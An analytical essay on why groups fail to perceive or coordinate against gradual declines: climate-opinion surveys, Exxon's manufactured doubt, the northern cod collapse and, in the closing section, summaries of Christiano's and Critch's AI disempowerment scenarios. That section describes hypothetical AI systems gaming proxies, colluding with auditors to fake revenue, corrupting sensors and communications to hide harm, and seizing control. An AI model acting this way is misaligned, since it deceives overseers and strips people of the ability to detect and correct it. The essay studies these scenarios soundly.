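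Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they would contribute 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. On average, they guessed that 43 percent of people in their country would say the same, Our World in Data reports. A majority was willing to contribute in 114 of the countries, but in 110 countries most people thought the willing were a minority, according to Evans's (2024) interview with the four economists, *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*. Larger shares wanted their government to do more (89 percent) or said that people in their country should try to fight global warming (86 percent).

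People who have no idea of the answer may guess near 50 percent, which would make any large majority look underestimated. But IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*, the project's website, reports that people guessed too low in every country, including the 11 where the willing were not a majority. A habit of guessing near the middle therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

A more serious problem is that people can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything. If many of the 69 percent would refuse when actually asked to pay, the guess of 43 percent might be closer to what people would do. Respondents would then underestimate how many of their neighbours say yes but be right not to rely on those answers. The economists also warn against treating the answers as support for a particular policy, because that support would depend on whether people thought the policy fair and effective. Willingness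 was lower in richer countries, at 62 percent in the richest fifth.

Andre and his co-authors think the gap matters because people are "conditional cooperators", who give more when they believe that others give too. If so, publishing the 69 percent figure would increase cooperation. But people can also respond to such news by leaving the work to others. Davide Cantoni and colleagues found this in Hong Kong in 2016, where students became less likely to join a protest march after learning that more of their fellow students planned to go than they had thought. The global survey measured beliefs but did not test the effect of correcting them.

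The economists suggest that the gap may exist partly because people see slow progress on climate change and wrongly infer that few others care. They also blame media attention to a small number of sceptics and the efforts of special interest groups.

### Manufactured doubt

An organisation that profits from a decline may try to persuade others that the decline is not happening, or that nobody can be sure. Historians call this manufactured doubt. Even without winning the argument, the organisation gains as long as the question seems open and governments wait for an answer.

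The best-documented example is probably the oil company Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked every global temperature projection they could find in the work of the company's scientists. They found 16, dated 1977 to 2003, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academics, and the other four came from other researchers' work.

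Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections by Exxon's scientists were accurate when checked against temperatures up to 2019, depending on the method of comparison. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from the same period. The scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

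The company said something different in public. *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that in August 1988 a public relations manager described the scientific consensus in a draft memo, then advised the company to "Emphasize the uncertainty". In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to predict how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's own 1982 projection had put the temperature difference at 1.3°C.

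Naomi Oreskes and Geoffrey Supran had earlier compared 187 of the company's documents. Their Los Angeles Times article *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) reported that 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers by its scientists accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans. Of its advertorials (paid opinion pieces in newspapers), 12 percent accepted this and 81 percent expressed doubt. Some of the advertorials came from Mobil before the merger, so part of the contrast is between two separate companies. This objection does not apply to statements Raymond and Tillerson made as heads of the merged company.

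ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that "those who suggest 'we knew' are wrong" and that critics had recast well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. He told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed alongside other scientists' and that its research had produced nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 peer-reviewed ones that it made public. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the company had not addressed the specific findings about its projections. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reported that Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, had disputed the earlier study in the journal that published it.

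The reply is a good answer to the charge that Exxon kept its science secret, but Oreskes and Supran say they never made that charge. It does not explain why the advertisements and the chief executives contradicted that science. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, since both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to divest from them. They disclose this, and anyone can compare the projections with the temperature record. However, neither of their studies measures how much the company's statements delayed action.

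### Would publication have changed the outcome?

The information test is hard to apply to global warming because scientists outside Exxon were already telling the public the truth. James Hansen of NASA testified to the US Senate in 1988, and his projections were, if anything, slightly less accurate than Exxon's. If Exxon had published all its memos in 1985, climate scientists would have learned very little about the climate.

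Other people would have learned that an oil company agreed with the scientists, and that might have persuaded them more than another scientific paper. Suppose a voter thinks a reported decline is equally likely to be serious or trivial. An environmental group would warn about the decline 95 percent of the time if it were serious, but also 80 percent of the time if it were trivial. Its warning should raise the voter's estimate of the chance that the decline is serious only from 50 to 54 percent. A company that profits from the decline would say it was serious 30 percent of the time if it were, but only 2 percent of the time if it were trivial. Its statement should raise the voter's estimate from 50 to 94 percent.

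On the same figures, the company's denial should lower the voter's estimate only to 42 percent, because the voter expects a denial either way. Manufactured doubt works better on people who don't know who is paying for it, or who mistake the company for a neutral expert. It can also affect people who remain convinced, if they think others believe the denial and so won't act.

An admission by Exxon in the 1980s would probably have made it harder for politicians to call the science unsettled. It would not have replaced fossil fuels or removed each country's incentive to let others cut first. The company publicly acknowledged human-caused warming in 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times, and global emissions have risen since. This is an imperfect guide to what an admission 20 years earlier would have done, because there was more time to act then. On the information test, publication by the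 right party might have brought action forward but was unlikely to be enough.

### A third failure, or a mixture?

These cases are better understood as mixtures of the two failures than as a third kind. The boat owners who got letters knew all about the fish but were missing a fact about each other. That fact mattered only because each owner needed the others to hold back. The case passes the information test, because a public meeting could have saved the stock, but it would also pass the agreement test. The same is true of a crowd in which everybody is waiting for somebody else.

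When a company manufactures doubt about a decline, the kind of failure depends on the group. The public fails to perceive the decline or its seriousness, while the company knows about it and has a conflict of interest. The tenants who praise the salty water are in a similar position to the public if their landlords punish complaints, except that each tenant can taste the salt and is unaware only of what the others would say.

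The remedy depends on whether anyone gains from keeping people silent or in doubt. If nobody gains from the silence, someone can end it with little effort by calling a meeting or publishing a survey. But a company that gains from doubt can dispute the next measurement as easily as the last one, unless penalties from a court or regulator deter it from misleading people.

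## The northern cod collapse: who knew, and who could act

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, in three areas that fisheries managers label 2J, 3K and 3L. The southernmost, 3L, reaches onto the northern Grand Banks. Managers treat the cod in all three as one stock, 2J3KL, and set separate quotas for other cod nearby. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, after about five centuries of fishing.

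Two fleets shared the stock. Inshore fishers used traps, nets and lines from small boats to catch cod that came to the coast to feed. Offshore trawlers fished the dense shoals that gathered in deeper water to spawn. From 1977 Canada's fisheries minister set the total quota, with advice from government scientists. The minister could therefore order every boat in Canadian waters to stop, a power no pumper in West Basin had over the others. What ministers knew, and when, is especially important for this reason.

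### From the 1968 peak to the closure

*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, reports that boats caught an average of about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year in the century before 1950. European trawlers then pushed the catch to 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock collapsed for the first time. The quotas introduced in 1973 were too high to limit anyone's catch.

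In 1977 Canada declared a fishing zone 200 nautical miles wide and removed most foreign trawlers. It aimed to catch about 20 percent of the fishable stock each year, half the previous goal. Fisheries scientists call this target F0.1, the rate of fishing at which a little more effort would add a tenth as much to the catch from each generation of fish as it would in a barely fished stock.

The table gives catches and quotas in thousands of tonnes, mostly from Emery, next to what government scientists and official reviewers were advising:

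| Year | Inshore catch | Total catch | Quota | Advice at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | – | 800 | none | – |
| 1974 | 35 | 372 | 657 | – |
| 1978 | 81 | 138 | 135 | catch 20% and let the stock rebuild |
| 1982 | 113 | 230 | 230 | the stock is growing |
| 1986 | 72 | 251 | 266 | the stock is growing |
| 1988 | 101 | 269 | 266 | the stock is growing |
| 1989 | 103 | 253 | 235 | 125 to meet the target |
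| 1990 | 113 | 219 | 199 | reduce the fishing rate by at least a third |
| 1991 | 60 | 150 | 190 | 100 to meet the target; 150 and 170 as other options |
| 1992 | – | closed in July | 120 | 50 to meet the target |

By 1992 the spawning stock, the fish old enough to breed, was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 tonnes four years earlier and 1.6 million tonnes thirty years earlier. On 2 July the government announced a two-year moratorium, with emergency payments for about 19,000 fishers and plant workers. *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* (Hutchings, 2022) puts the total job losses at 30,000 to 40,000, about a tenth of the working population. This total presumably includes people who depended on the fishery indirectly.

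### How the scientists counted too many fish

Nobody can count cod directly, so the scientists worked backwards from catches. Once almost all the fish born in a given year have been caught or have died, scientists can calculate how many there were by adding up the catches and allowing for natural deaths. For northern cod, this method takes about five years to give a reliable answer. Most of the fish in the current year's stock are still alive, so scientists have to estimate what share of them the boats caught. A catch of 200,000 tonnes would mean a stock of a million tonnes if the boats caught 20 percent of it, but only 500,000 tonnes if they caught 40 percent.

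To choose between such figures, the scientists looked at two indicators of whether the stock was growing: an autumn survey by a research ship and the commercial catch rate, meaning how much the trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. The catch rate can mislead because trawler captains do not fish at random.

Suppose a million tonnes of cod are spread evenly over 100 squares of sea, and a trawler catches five tonnes an hour in any of them. The stock then halves, and the remaining fish crowd into 50 squares, as densely as before. A captain with good fish-finding equipment goes to one of those squares and still catches five tonnes an hour. A research ship that fishes squares at random finds half of them empty, so its average catch falls by half. Someone who judges the stock by the trawler's catch rate will conclude that nothing has changed.

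A quota based on an overestimate of the stock allows too much fishing. If scientists believe there are still a million tonnes of cod when only 500,000 remain, a 20 percent quota lets the fleet catch 200,000 tonnes, or 40 percent of the actual stock. The fleet takes twice the intended share without breaking any rule.

Better equipment and more experienced captains have the same effect as crowding, because they raise the catch rate without adding fish. They probably account for more of the error than crowding does in the early 1980s, when older cod were still widespread. The fish crowded together later, and by 1992 only a few large concentrations remained along the edge of the continental shelf. Shelton (2005) cautions that researchers had not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data, and sets out to test the one about catch rates in *Did over-reliance on commercial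 catch rate data precipitate the collapse*.

The scientists also expected good news. For *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis* (1991), Finlayson interviewed many of those involved, including Jean-Jacques Maguire, who became chair of the scientific advisory committee in 1989. Maguire recalled that after the foreign trawlers left, he and his colleagues assumed for "five, six, seven years" that the rate of fishing must have fallen. In fact, the boats were fishing as hard as ever and had probably become more efficient.

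Each year's new data showed that earlier estimates had been too high. Finlayson reproduces these figures, in millions of tonnes, from a critique published in 1986:

| Stock in | Early estimate | Estimate made in 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.21 (made in 1980) | 0.74 | −39% |
| 1981 | 1.37 (made in 1982) | 0.82 | −40% |
| 1983 | 1.55 (made in 1984) | 1.10 | −29% |

Finlayson argues that the revisions do not support the claim that the stock was rebuilding. The revised figures still rise from one row to the next, so the stock could have been growing from a much lower level. But the 1983 figure had been revised for only two years, and if it eventually fell as far as the others had, much of the apparent growth would disappear. By 1986, anyone who compared the old assessments could see a pattern of errors in the same direction.

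*Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris 1990), the official review of the assessments, concluded that "false data signals" had lulled the scientists, who were also overconfident in their predictions. The true rate of fishing since 1977 had been at least double the target. The panel, led by Harris, believed that the stock had nevertheless grown until at least 1984, mainly because many young fish had survived in earlier years. It acknowledged that its criticism benefited from hindsight and that the scientists had only short records. They had been assessing the stock in earnest since about 1977, and the biologist in the invented example would have had only a 9 percent chance of detecting a decline with ten yearly surveys.

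Optimistic forecasts also did damage. In 1982 a government task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987, but the quota never came close to that. Owners of boats and fish plants still need fish to pay for them when a forecast proves wrong. Harris's panel warned that every new licence and loan created someone who expected enough fish to justify it. It added that excess boats could hide the true rate of fishing, because scientists would underestimate the effort behind each catch.

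### Who gave warning before 1989

Inshore fishers were the first to raise doubts. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. According to *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, they were questioning the official estimates by 1985 and blamed the trawlers for their falling catch. Government scientists replied that cold water had kept the cod away from the coast.

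Inshore fishers were well placed to notice a shortage because they mostly waited for the fish to come to them and could not easily keep their catches up by chasing the last shoals. But their catches were not a reliable guide either. In 1990, two years before the closure, they caught 113,000 tonnes, as much as in 1982, so anyone relying on inshore catches alone would have thought the danger had passed.

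In 1986 the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association commissioned a review from three biologists at Memorial University, Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green. They concluded that boats had caught 30 to 50 percent of the stock each year since 1977. They thought this was far too much for the stock to grow, and asked officials to take that possibility much more seriously. The Department of Fisheries and Oceans dismissed the review as superficial and biased. The biologists had written it in four weeks for a client with an interest in the result. Maguire later said that their analysis was somewhat naive and so "easy for us to discount".

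George Winters, a senior scientist inside the department, had reached much the same view. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, 1997) describes a paper he presented to the advisory committee in November 1986. Winters wrote that the department had overestimated the stock since 1977 by relying too much on trawler catch rates. He found that inshore catches fell when the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock, and he blamed the inshore failures on overfishing caused by "persistently inappropriate advice" on quotas.

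The committee partly agreed. It acknowledged that earlier assessments had overestimated the stock every year since 1977, and that meeting the target would have required catches 30 to 70 percent lower than it had advised. It also noted that the trawlers' catch rates had been rising since 1983 while the research surveys showed a decline. Yet it described this uncertainty as "not unusual" for a cod stock and repeated the June assessment, which showed growth. The department kept criticising Keats and his co-authors in public without mentioning that its own committee had confirmed their main point.

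One reason may have been an honest mistake. The research survey in the autumn of 1986 found far more cod than earlier surveys had, so the survey and the trawlers' catch rates now seemed to confirm each other. The scientists used the result in the 1987 assessment. Hutchings and colleagues argue that the scientists should have distrusted it, because the stock could not have grown so much in one year.

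Public criticism continued, and in August 1987 the minister, Tom Siddon, ordered an outside review by a group under the American fisheries scientist Lee Alverson. In its summary, the group concluded that growth might have been overestimated but that the stock still seemed to be increasing slowly. The department put fishing mortality in 1986 at 0.21, close to the target of 0.20, at which boats take a little under a fifth of the fish a year. In its appendices, however, the group considered anything from 0.2 to 0.4 plausible. At 0.3 the stock would have stopped growing in 1984, and at 0.4 it would have been slowly shrinking since then.

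Finlayson suspects that the group privately thought worse of the department's work than it wrote, but calls the evidence for this inconclusive. A simpler reading is that the group did not know which figure was right. The department responded with more certainty. In February 1988 it published a booklet, *The Science of Cod*, which assured readers that the stock had grown fivefold since 1976 and was "still growing". Bernard Brown, who worked in the department's communications office, told Finlayson that he had advised humility, but that officials took a report that quibbled with their science and ran around saying "look, aren't we great!"

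### The cuts of 1989 to 1992

In January 1989, with two more years of data and better statistical methods, the department's scientists found that the stock was about a third smaller than they had estimated in 1987. To meet the 20 percent target, the quota would have to fall from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000. In February Siddon set it at 235,000, to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". He made 22 percent of the cut the target required. Under a rule the department had had since 1988, which phased in changes by going halfway each year, the quota would have been about 195,000.

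Siddon also appointed the Harris panel, which reported a year later. It estimated fishing mortality at 0.45 or higher, meaning that boats were taking about a third of the fish. It urged the government to cut mortality to 0.30 or lower at once, and to 0.20 as soon as possible. The government accepted the report's basic principles but refused to cut the 1990 quota any further because of the hardship this would cause. That quota was 199,000 tonnes, and boats caught 219,000.

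The following year's decision is harder to attribute to politicians alone. The scientific committee presented three options for 1991. A quota of 100,000 tonnes would meet the target rate of fishing, 150,000 would follow the half-way rule, and 170,000 would allow twice the target rate. But the committee also advised that there was no need to meet the target that year. A second committee, of industry and government representatives, therefore never considered 100,000 tonnes and debated 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 instead. The minister chose 190,000, which was 20,000 more than the scientists' highest option.

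Nobody in these official discussions predicted a collapse. Harris's panel warned that current catches could cause a "potentially very serious decline" but saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, a profile of the stock for an ocean research programme, noted that the stock had shrunk by about 10 percent in 1989 and 1990. It still forecast growth if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes, because the cod born in 1986 and 1987 appeared unusually numerous.

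*The Role of Weak Fisheries Science* gives a later estimate that the stock shrank from 1.14 million tonnes in 1985 to 488,000 by late 1989. If that is right, the cuts fell well short, because boats still caught about 45 percent of the stock in 1990. A catch of 125,000 tonnes would have been 26 percent, which was still above the target but much less destructive. Boats caught 622,000 tonnes from 1989 to 1991. Keeping to 125,000 a year would have left 247,000 tonnes more in the sea, before allowing for growth or natural deaths. That might not have prevented a closure, but there would probably have been many more fish left when it began.

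### Did the department suppress its scientists?

Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich blamed the way Canada organised its fisheries science. They argued that the department's insistence on a single official position hid disagreements and uncertainties that ministers and the public needed to know about. The advisory committee published its consensus, but the public could not see the reports of its specialist subcommittees. The department also withheld survey data from its own scientists who did not normally take part in the assessments.

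Winters's paper and the committee's response are their best evidence from the years before the collapse. Some of their other examples come from after the closure. In 1995 the department reprimanded a scientist who had told a newspaper that the loss of the cod was "simply overfishing" and had nothing to do with seals or the environment. Incidents like this show how the department handled arguments about the collapse, but they can't have helped cause it.

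A graph that accompanied the 1992 moratorium projected that the spawning stock would grow more than sixfold in two years, which implied growth of at least 126 percent a year. Published estimates for northern cod were between 9 and 19 percent, and at those rates the same recovery would take about 10 to 21 years. Hutchings recounts that officials and scientists heavily criticised the projections at a meeting, but learned that it was too late because the minister already had the graph in his briefing papers. The government also based the length of the support payments on the two-year forecast, and told people who had just lost their work that they could expect to be fishing again in 1994.

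The article caused a public quarrel. *Battle over fisheries policy*, published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, reports that the department's deputy minister accused the article's authors and publisher of "tabloid journalism". Thirty-six scientists signed a letter defending the authors. Ransom Myers, who had recently left the department, told a newspaper that the department suppressed papers whose conclusions it disliked, and two senior officials sued him over his comments.

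One of those officials, William Doubleday, gave the department's reply to a parliamentary committee, recorded in the Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Evidence* (1997). He said that Hutchings and his co-authors had quoted documents selectively and that their examples did not hold up when read closely. He said the reprimanded scientist had been asked about a particular paper and had attributed to it a conclusion it did not contain. Doubleday had chaired the advisory committee for a time in the 1980s, and said that nobody had ever asked him to change data or advice. He also pointed out that no country's assessments at that time included a formal risk analysis, and said that all the forecasts of collapse he had seen "were made after it happened".

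Doubleday was right that nobody had forecast the scale or speed of the collapse. Keats and Winters had warned of overfishing, which is a weaker claim. Doubleday's point about risk analysis is also fair, but the department didn't need a new method to tell the public in 1986 that its own committee had found nine years of overestimates. Doubleday was defending the branch he directed, and Hutchings and his co-authors were arguing for an independent body to replace the existing arrangement, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. The evidence supports the charge that the department gave the public a confident conclusion while some of its own experts had good reasons to doubt it, but not the charge of deliberate falsification.

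### Was it cold water?

When the government closed the fishery, it said that the decline was "due primarily to ecological factors", above all the extreme cold of 1991. If that was right, the failures to perceive the decline and to coordinate a response matter less, because neither an earlier warning nor a lower quota could have prevented the cold. Scientists at an international meeting a month earlier had agreed that the stock had recently declined rapidly, but they found the cause unclear. They concluded that seals might have contributed but could not account for the loss.

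Hutchings disputes that 1991 was exceptional. The water near St John's was unusually cold at the surface, but not between 50 metres and 175 metres, near the bottom. The cod had also lived through longer and colder periods between the mid-19th and early 20th centuries, apparently without serious effects on catches. But by 1991 the stock was smaller, and a bad year can destroy a small population more easily.

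Other researchers still think a large environmental change contributed, because cod declined across much of the north-west Atlantic between 1985 and the early 1990s. But boats were also fishing many of those stocks heavily, so the shared timing doesn't settle the question. The two explanations are compatible, since cold water may have determined when the stock collapsed, while overfishing had left it too small to recover from the cold. In *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, Schijns, Froese and colleagues attribute the crash to industrial trawling under a "seemingly sophisticated management regime". The fishery had survived centuries of bad winters before the trawlers arrived, so trawling is the more likely cause.

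### The two tests, period by period

Before 1986 the case is mainly a failure to perceive. Ministers raised the quota because their scientists told them the stock was growing, and both believed boats were taking about a fifth of it. On the information test, a true estimate in 1980 or 1982 would probably have made a large difference. The government had just held the quota to 135,000 tonnes so the stock could rebuild, and much of what it needed to do was refuse to expand. Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* reports that, in Schijns and colleagues' model, careful management at that point could have led to lasting catches of about 200,000 tonnes a year. Actual catches from 1982 to 1990 averaged only slightly more, about 240,000 tonnes, but the lasting catches depended on restraint earlier, while the stock was still recovering.

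The agreement test is less certain for these years, though it matters less if nobody knew there was anything to agree on. Trawler owners and banks wanted growth, and by 1981 many fishing companies were in financial trouble. The owners and banks might have resisted a lower quota even if they had seen the right figures. They would have been easier to persuade before they had paid for boats and plants that depended on larger catches.

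Between 1986 and 1988, inshore fishers suspected overfishing, Keats and Winters had evidence of it, and the advisory committee knew that its past estimates had been too high. But the minister, who had the power to stop the decline, relied on the official assessment, which still showed the stock growing. Under the definition used here, Canada had not yet perceived the decline, because the knowledge had not reached him in a form he had reason to trust.

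In 1989, when the scientists announced a similar finding, Siddon cut the quota by 12 percent. That is the best guide to what a public admission in 1986 would have achieved, and it makes the answer to the information test a qualified yes. An admission would probably have brought the first cuts forward by two years, though they would probably have been too small. It would also have ended the department's campaign against its critics, because the department could no longer have dismissed inshore fishers as an interest group if the government's own committee had agreed with them.

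The northern cod fishery fails the agreement test for 1986 to 1988, because inshore fishers would gladly have accepted limits on the trawlers but the trawler companies had no similar reason to accept them. This was a conflict of interest rather than a commons dilemma, since the minister already had the power to impose and enforce limits on both fleets.

From 1989 the failure to coordinate is much clearer. The minister knew that the boats were taking more than the target and knew what quota would meet it, but chose a higher one to protect jobs. A second warning, from Harris in 1990, did not change the decision. The companies and plant workers who would have lost income had reason to support the minister's choice, so there was no agreement on a lower quota to enforce. Compensation might have produced one. In May 1990 the government announced a five-year, $584-million programme to help the Atlantic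 fishery adjust, but it did not use the money to buy acceptance of the lower quota that Harris wanted.

Even in these years, though, ministers did not know how serious the problem was. Short electoral horizons do not easily explain the small cuts. Canada held federal elections in November 1988 and October 1993, and the fishery closed 15 months before the second. A government that cared only about votes and jobs would have had good reason to accept the 125,000-tonne quota in 1989 if it had known that the alternative was to lose the whole fishery within the same term. The answer to the information test is therefore no for the overfishing, which ministers knew about, but perhaps yes for the coming collapse, which they did not know about.

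Foreign boats added a real commons dilemma. On average only 3 to 5 percent of the stock was outside Canada's 200-mile limit, but in 1991 foreign boats caught an estimated 48,900 tonnes there, close to 30 percent of the total catch. The European Community argued that a ban on fishing outside the limit was unjustified while Canada fished the same stock inside it. In September 1992, after Canada had closed its own fishery, the Community agreed for the first time not to fish there the following year. It may have wanted proof that others would hold back, but by then there was little left to catch.

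### "Scientists warned and politicians ignored them"

Many accounts blame politicians for the collapse. *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), by the Canadian advocacy group Probe International, attributes the collapse of Canada's Atlantic groundfisheries to politicians who subsidised expansion to keep voters in work and set catches above scientists' recommendations. That is a fair description of northern cod in 1989, when the quota was almost twice what scientists had recommended. It is partly true of 1991, when the minister's quota exceeded every option the scientists had offered, though they had also told him that the target could wait.

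This account is wrong about the 1980s up to 1988, when the official scientific advice was itself too optimistic. The warnings then came from fishers, three university biologists and a scientist from another division of the department, and the department's scientists discounted them. William Schrank, an economist who studied the fishery, made a similar point during the quarrel of 1997, reminding critics of the government that "science has been wrong in the past".

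Official scientists overestimated the cod stock for about a decade, rejected or played down criticism that could have corrected them, and then gave advice that ministers only partly followed. Politicians share the blame, but they made their worst choices after much of the damage had occurred.

### The stock in 2026

The recovery took far longer than two years. The government allowed a small inshore fishery in 1998 but closed it again in 2003 after catch rates declined, according to the *Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod* (2006). The moratorium ended in 2024. In June 2026 the department placed the stock in its "healthy zone" and raised the quota from 38,000 tonnes to just under 60,000, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026). The new quota is still less than a quarter of the 1988 quota.

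The label "healthy" depends on where the department draws its lines as well as on the number of fish. A stock below the lower line, the limit reference point, is in the "critical zone" and at risk of serious harm. Hutchings wrote in 2022 that northern cod had still not risen above it. In 2023 the department extended its model of the stock back to 1954 and lowered the line. This moved the cod out of the critical zone without any sudden increase in fish, so part of the improvement in status since 2022 reflects the new standard. A longer record may well give a better standard, but lowering the line also invites the suspicion that officials have accepted a smaller stock as normal, which would be a shifting baseline.

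*In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) describes both hope and caution in Newfoundland. Alberto Wareham, who owns a fish plant, said that "nobody wants to repeat what happened in 1992". Tyler Eddy, a scientist at Memorial University's Marine Institute, did not expect the new quota to harm the stock. He estimated that boats were taking 5 to 7 percent of it a year, well below the usual standard of about 20 percent. The fishers' union gave VOCM a figure of 12 percent. Eddy and the union may be measuring the catch against different parts of the stock, but estimates of the share caught, which scientists got wrong in the 1980s, still differ.

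The cod off Newfoundland's south coast, a separate stock in an area called 3Ps, have not recovered. In November 2026 the department announced that efforts to rebuild the stock had not succeeded. *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reports that preliminary data put it at "some of its lowest levels", a slightly weaker claim than the headline. The department's main data on the spawning stock were unavailable for 2026. Officials still knew enough to plan a review of the rebuilding plan, so ignorance of the decline is no longer what prevents a recovery.

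## Which failure the stories of gradual AI disempowerment assume

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. This decline lies mostly in the future, so we can't look up what people knew during it, as we can with the old assessments that show what Canadian officials knew about the cod in 1986. The best guide to how it might happen is the scenarios that researchers have written. These differ in how much people know at each stage and in what keeps them from acting. The researchers were mostly interested in other questions, though, so some details may be there only to advance the plot.

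### Good figures and a vague unease

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that an AI catastrophe would probably not begin with a powerful machine taking its makers by surprise. He described the alternative in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes companies and governments much better at tasks that can be learned by trial and error, so they increasingly pursue measurable substitutes, or proxies, for what people care about. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants can't do this, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded.

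At first the proxies work well enough, and people correct them when they don't. Later, AI systems find ways to improve the figures without helping people. A police force that has to reduce complaints suppresses them. Legislators who need to appear to solve problems end up "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems".

Organisations have done something similar without AI. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives the example of CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and help decide officers' pay and promotion. Officers therefore had a reason to record less crime. Clarke, relying on a podcast, reports that recorded crime in New York was down 80 percent one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent.

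Many people in Christiano's 2019 story have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong", and some push for reform without knowing what to reform. Intellectual elites are unsure whether things are going badly, partly because people are getting richer. Some states try to slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". There may never be a moment when most people agree that society has gone off course.

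The public in this story, like the farmers of Mangareva, notices something but can't tell how serious it is, which counts as a failure to perceive. The states that slow down have noticed enough to act, but they fail because others don't join them. On the information test, a clear, early public explanation would probably have helped, because the reformers would have known what to demand. Each state would still have feared falling behind.

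In Christiano's second part, some AI systems learn to seek influence. They behave well while good behavior is the best way to gain influence, then stop during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, when people can no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. People probably do have "a general understanding of this dynamic", but they don't know how large the risk is, and prevention is expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. The players in the experiments with uncertain thresholds faced a similar difficulty.

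### Fear first, ignorance later

The order is different in Christiano (2021), *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Machine learning runs factories, investment funds and drones, and people can no longer follow the designs, so they judge the systems by results. Some early results turn out to be false. One factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine. People respond by adding cameras, sensors and auditors, then more auditors to check the first ones.

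At this stage it is already "a very scary situation" for many people. They still understand enough to shut down the new factories while experts work out what is happening. But no country can do so alone "without resigning yourself to military irrelevance", and AI systems supply good forecasts of what would happen if the United States stopped and China did not. (The forecasts come from the same kind of system that people would be switching off, though in the story they are accurate.)

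This is close to a commons dilemma between countries. Both might sign an enforceable agreement to stop, since each keeps going largely because of the other. The answer to the agreement test is only probably yes, because people are also getting beautiful new homes and useful products and can't say exactly what the harm is.

The failure to perceive comes later. For a time, watchdogs explain which developments are dangerous, and people act on their advice. Eventually, people "can't tell real scary stories from bogus scary stories". Some AI auditors always find nothing wrong, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms humans would understand. If an auditor raises the alarm at every factory, people can't use its alarms to tell which factories are dangerous.

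In the end the systems for detecting problems break down "in a way that leaves no trace on any of our reports". Machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Experts are not really surprised. In Christiano's telling, there was no sudden event that people could have avoided if they had known about it, so the answer to the information test is no. People lost the ability to see what was happening because they did not stop while they could still see it.

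Christiano didn't offer this story as his most likely future. He expected AI to be easier to align and society to handle it less competently. In the story, about three years pass between life becoming "kind of weird" and change becoming too fast to follow. His own guess was between three and 30 years, and he thought a slower version would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. Three years is very little time to negotiate a treaty, considering that West Basin's pumpers needed about 20.

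### Competition to automate

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) attributes disempowerment mainly to rivalry between companies. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler rejoins them, and it hardly matters who is at the front.

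Critch's main example is the pressure on companies to produce more. Companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of its members have replaced all their human workers.

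In the first version of the story, 1a, governments can't work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, because the companies have switched to digital currencies that leave no trail people can audit. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Competition law doesn't help, because it is based on harm to consumers and the goods are cheap. People eventually realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then no one can stop the companies, because their facilities are too well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.

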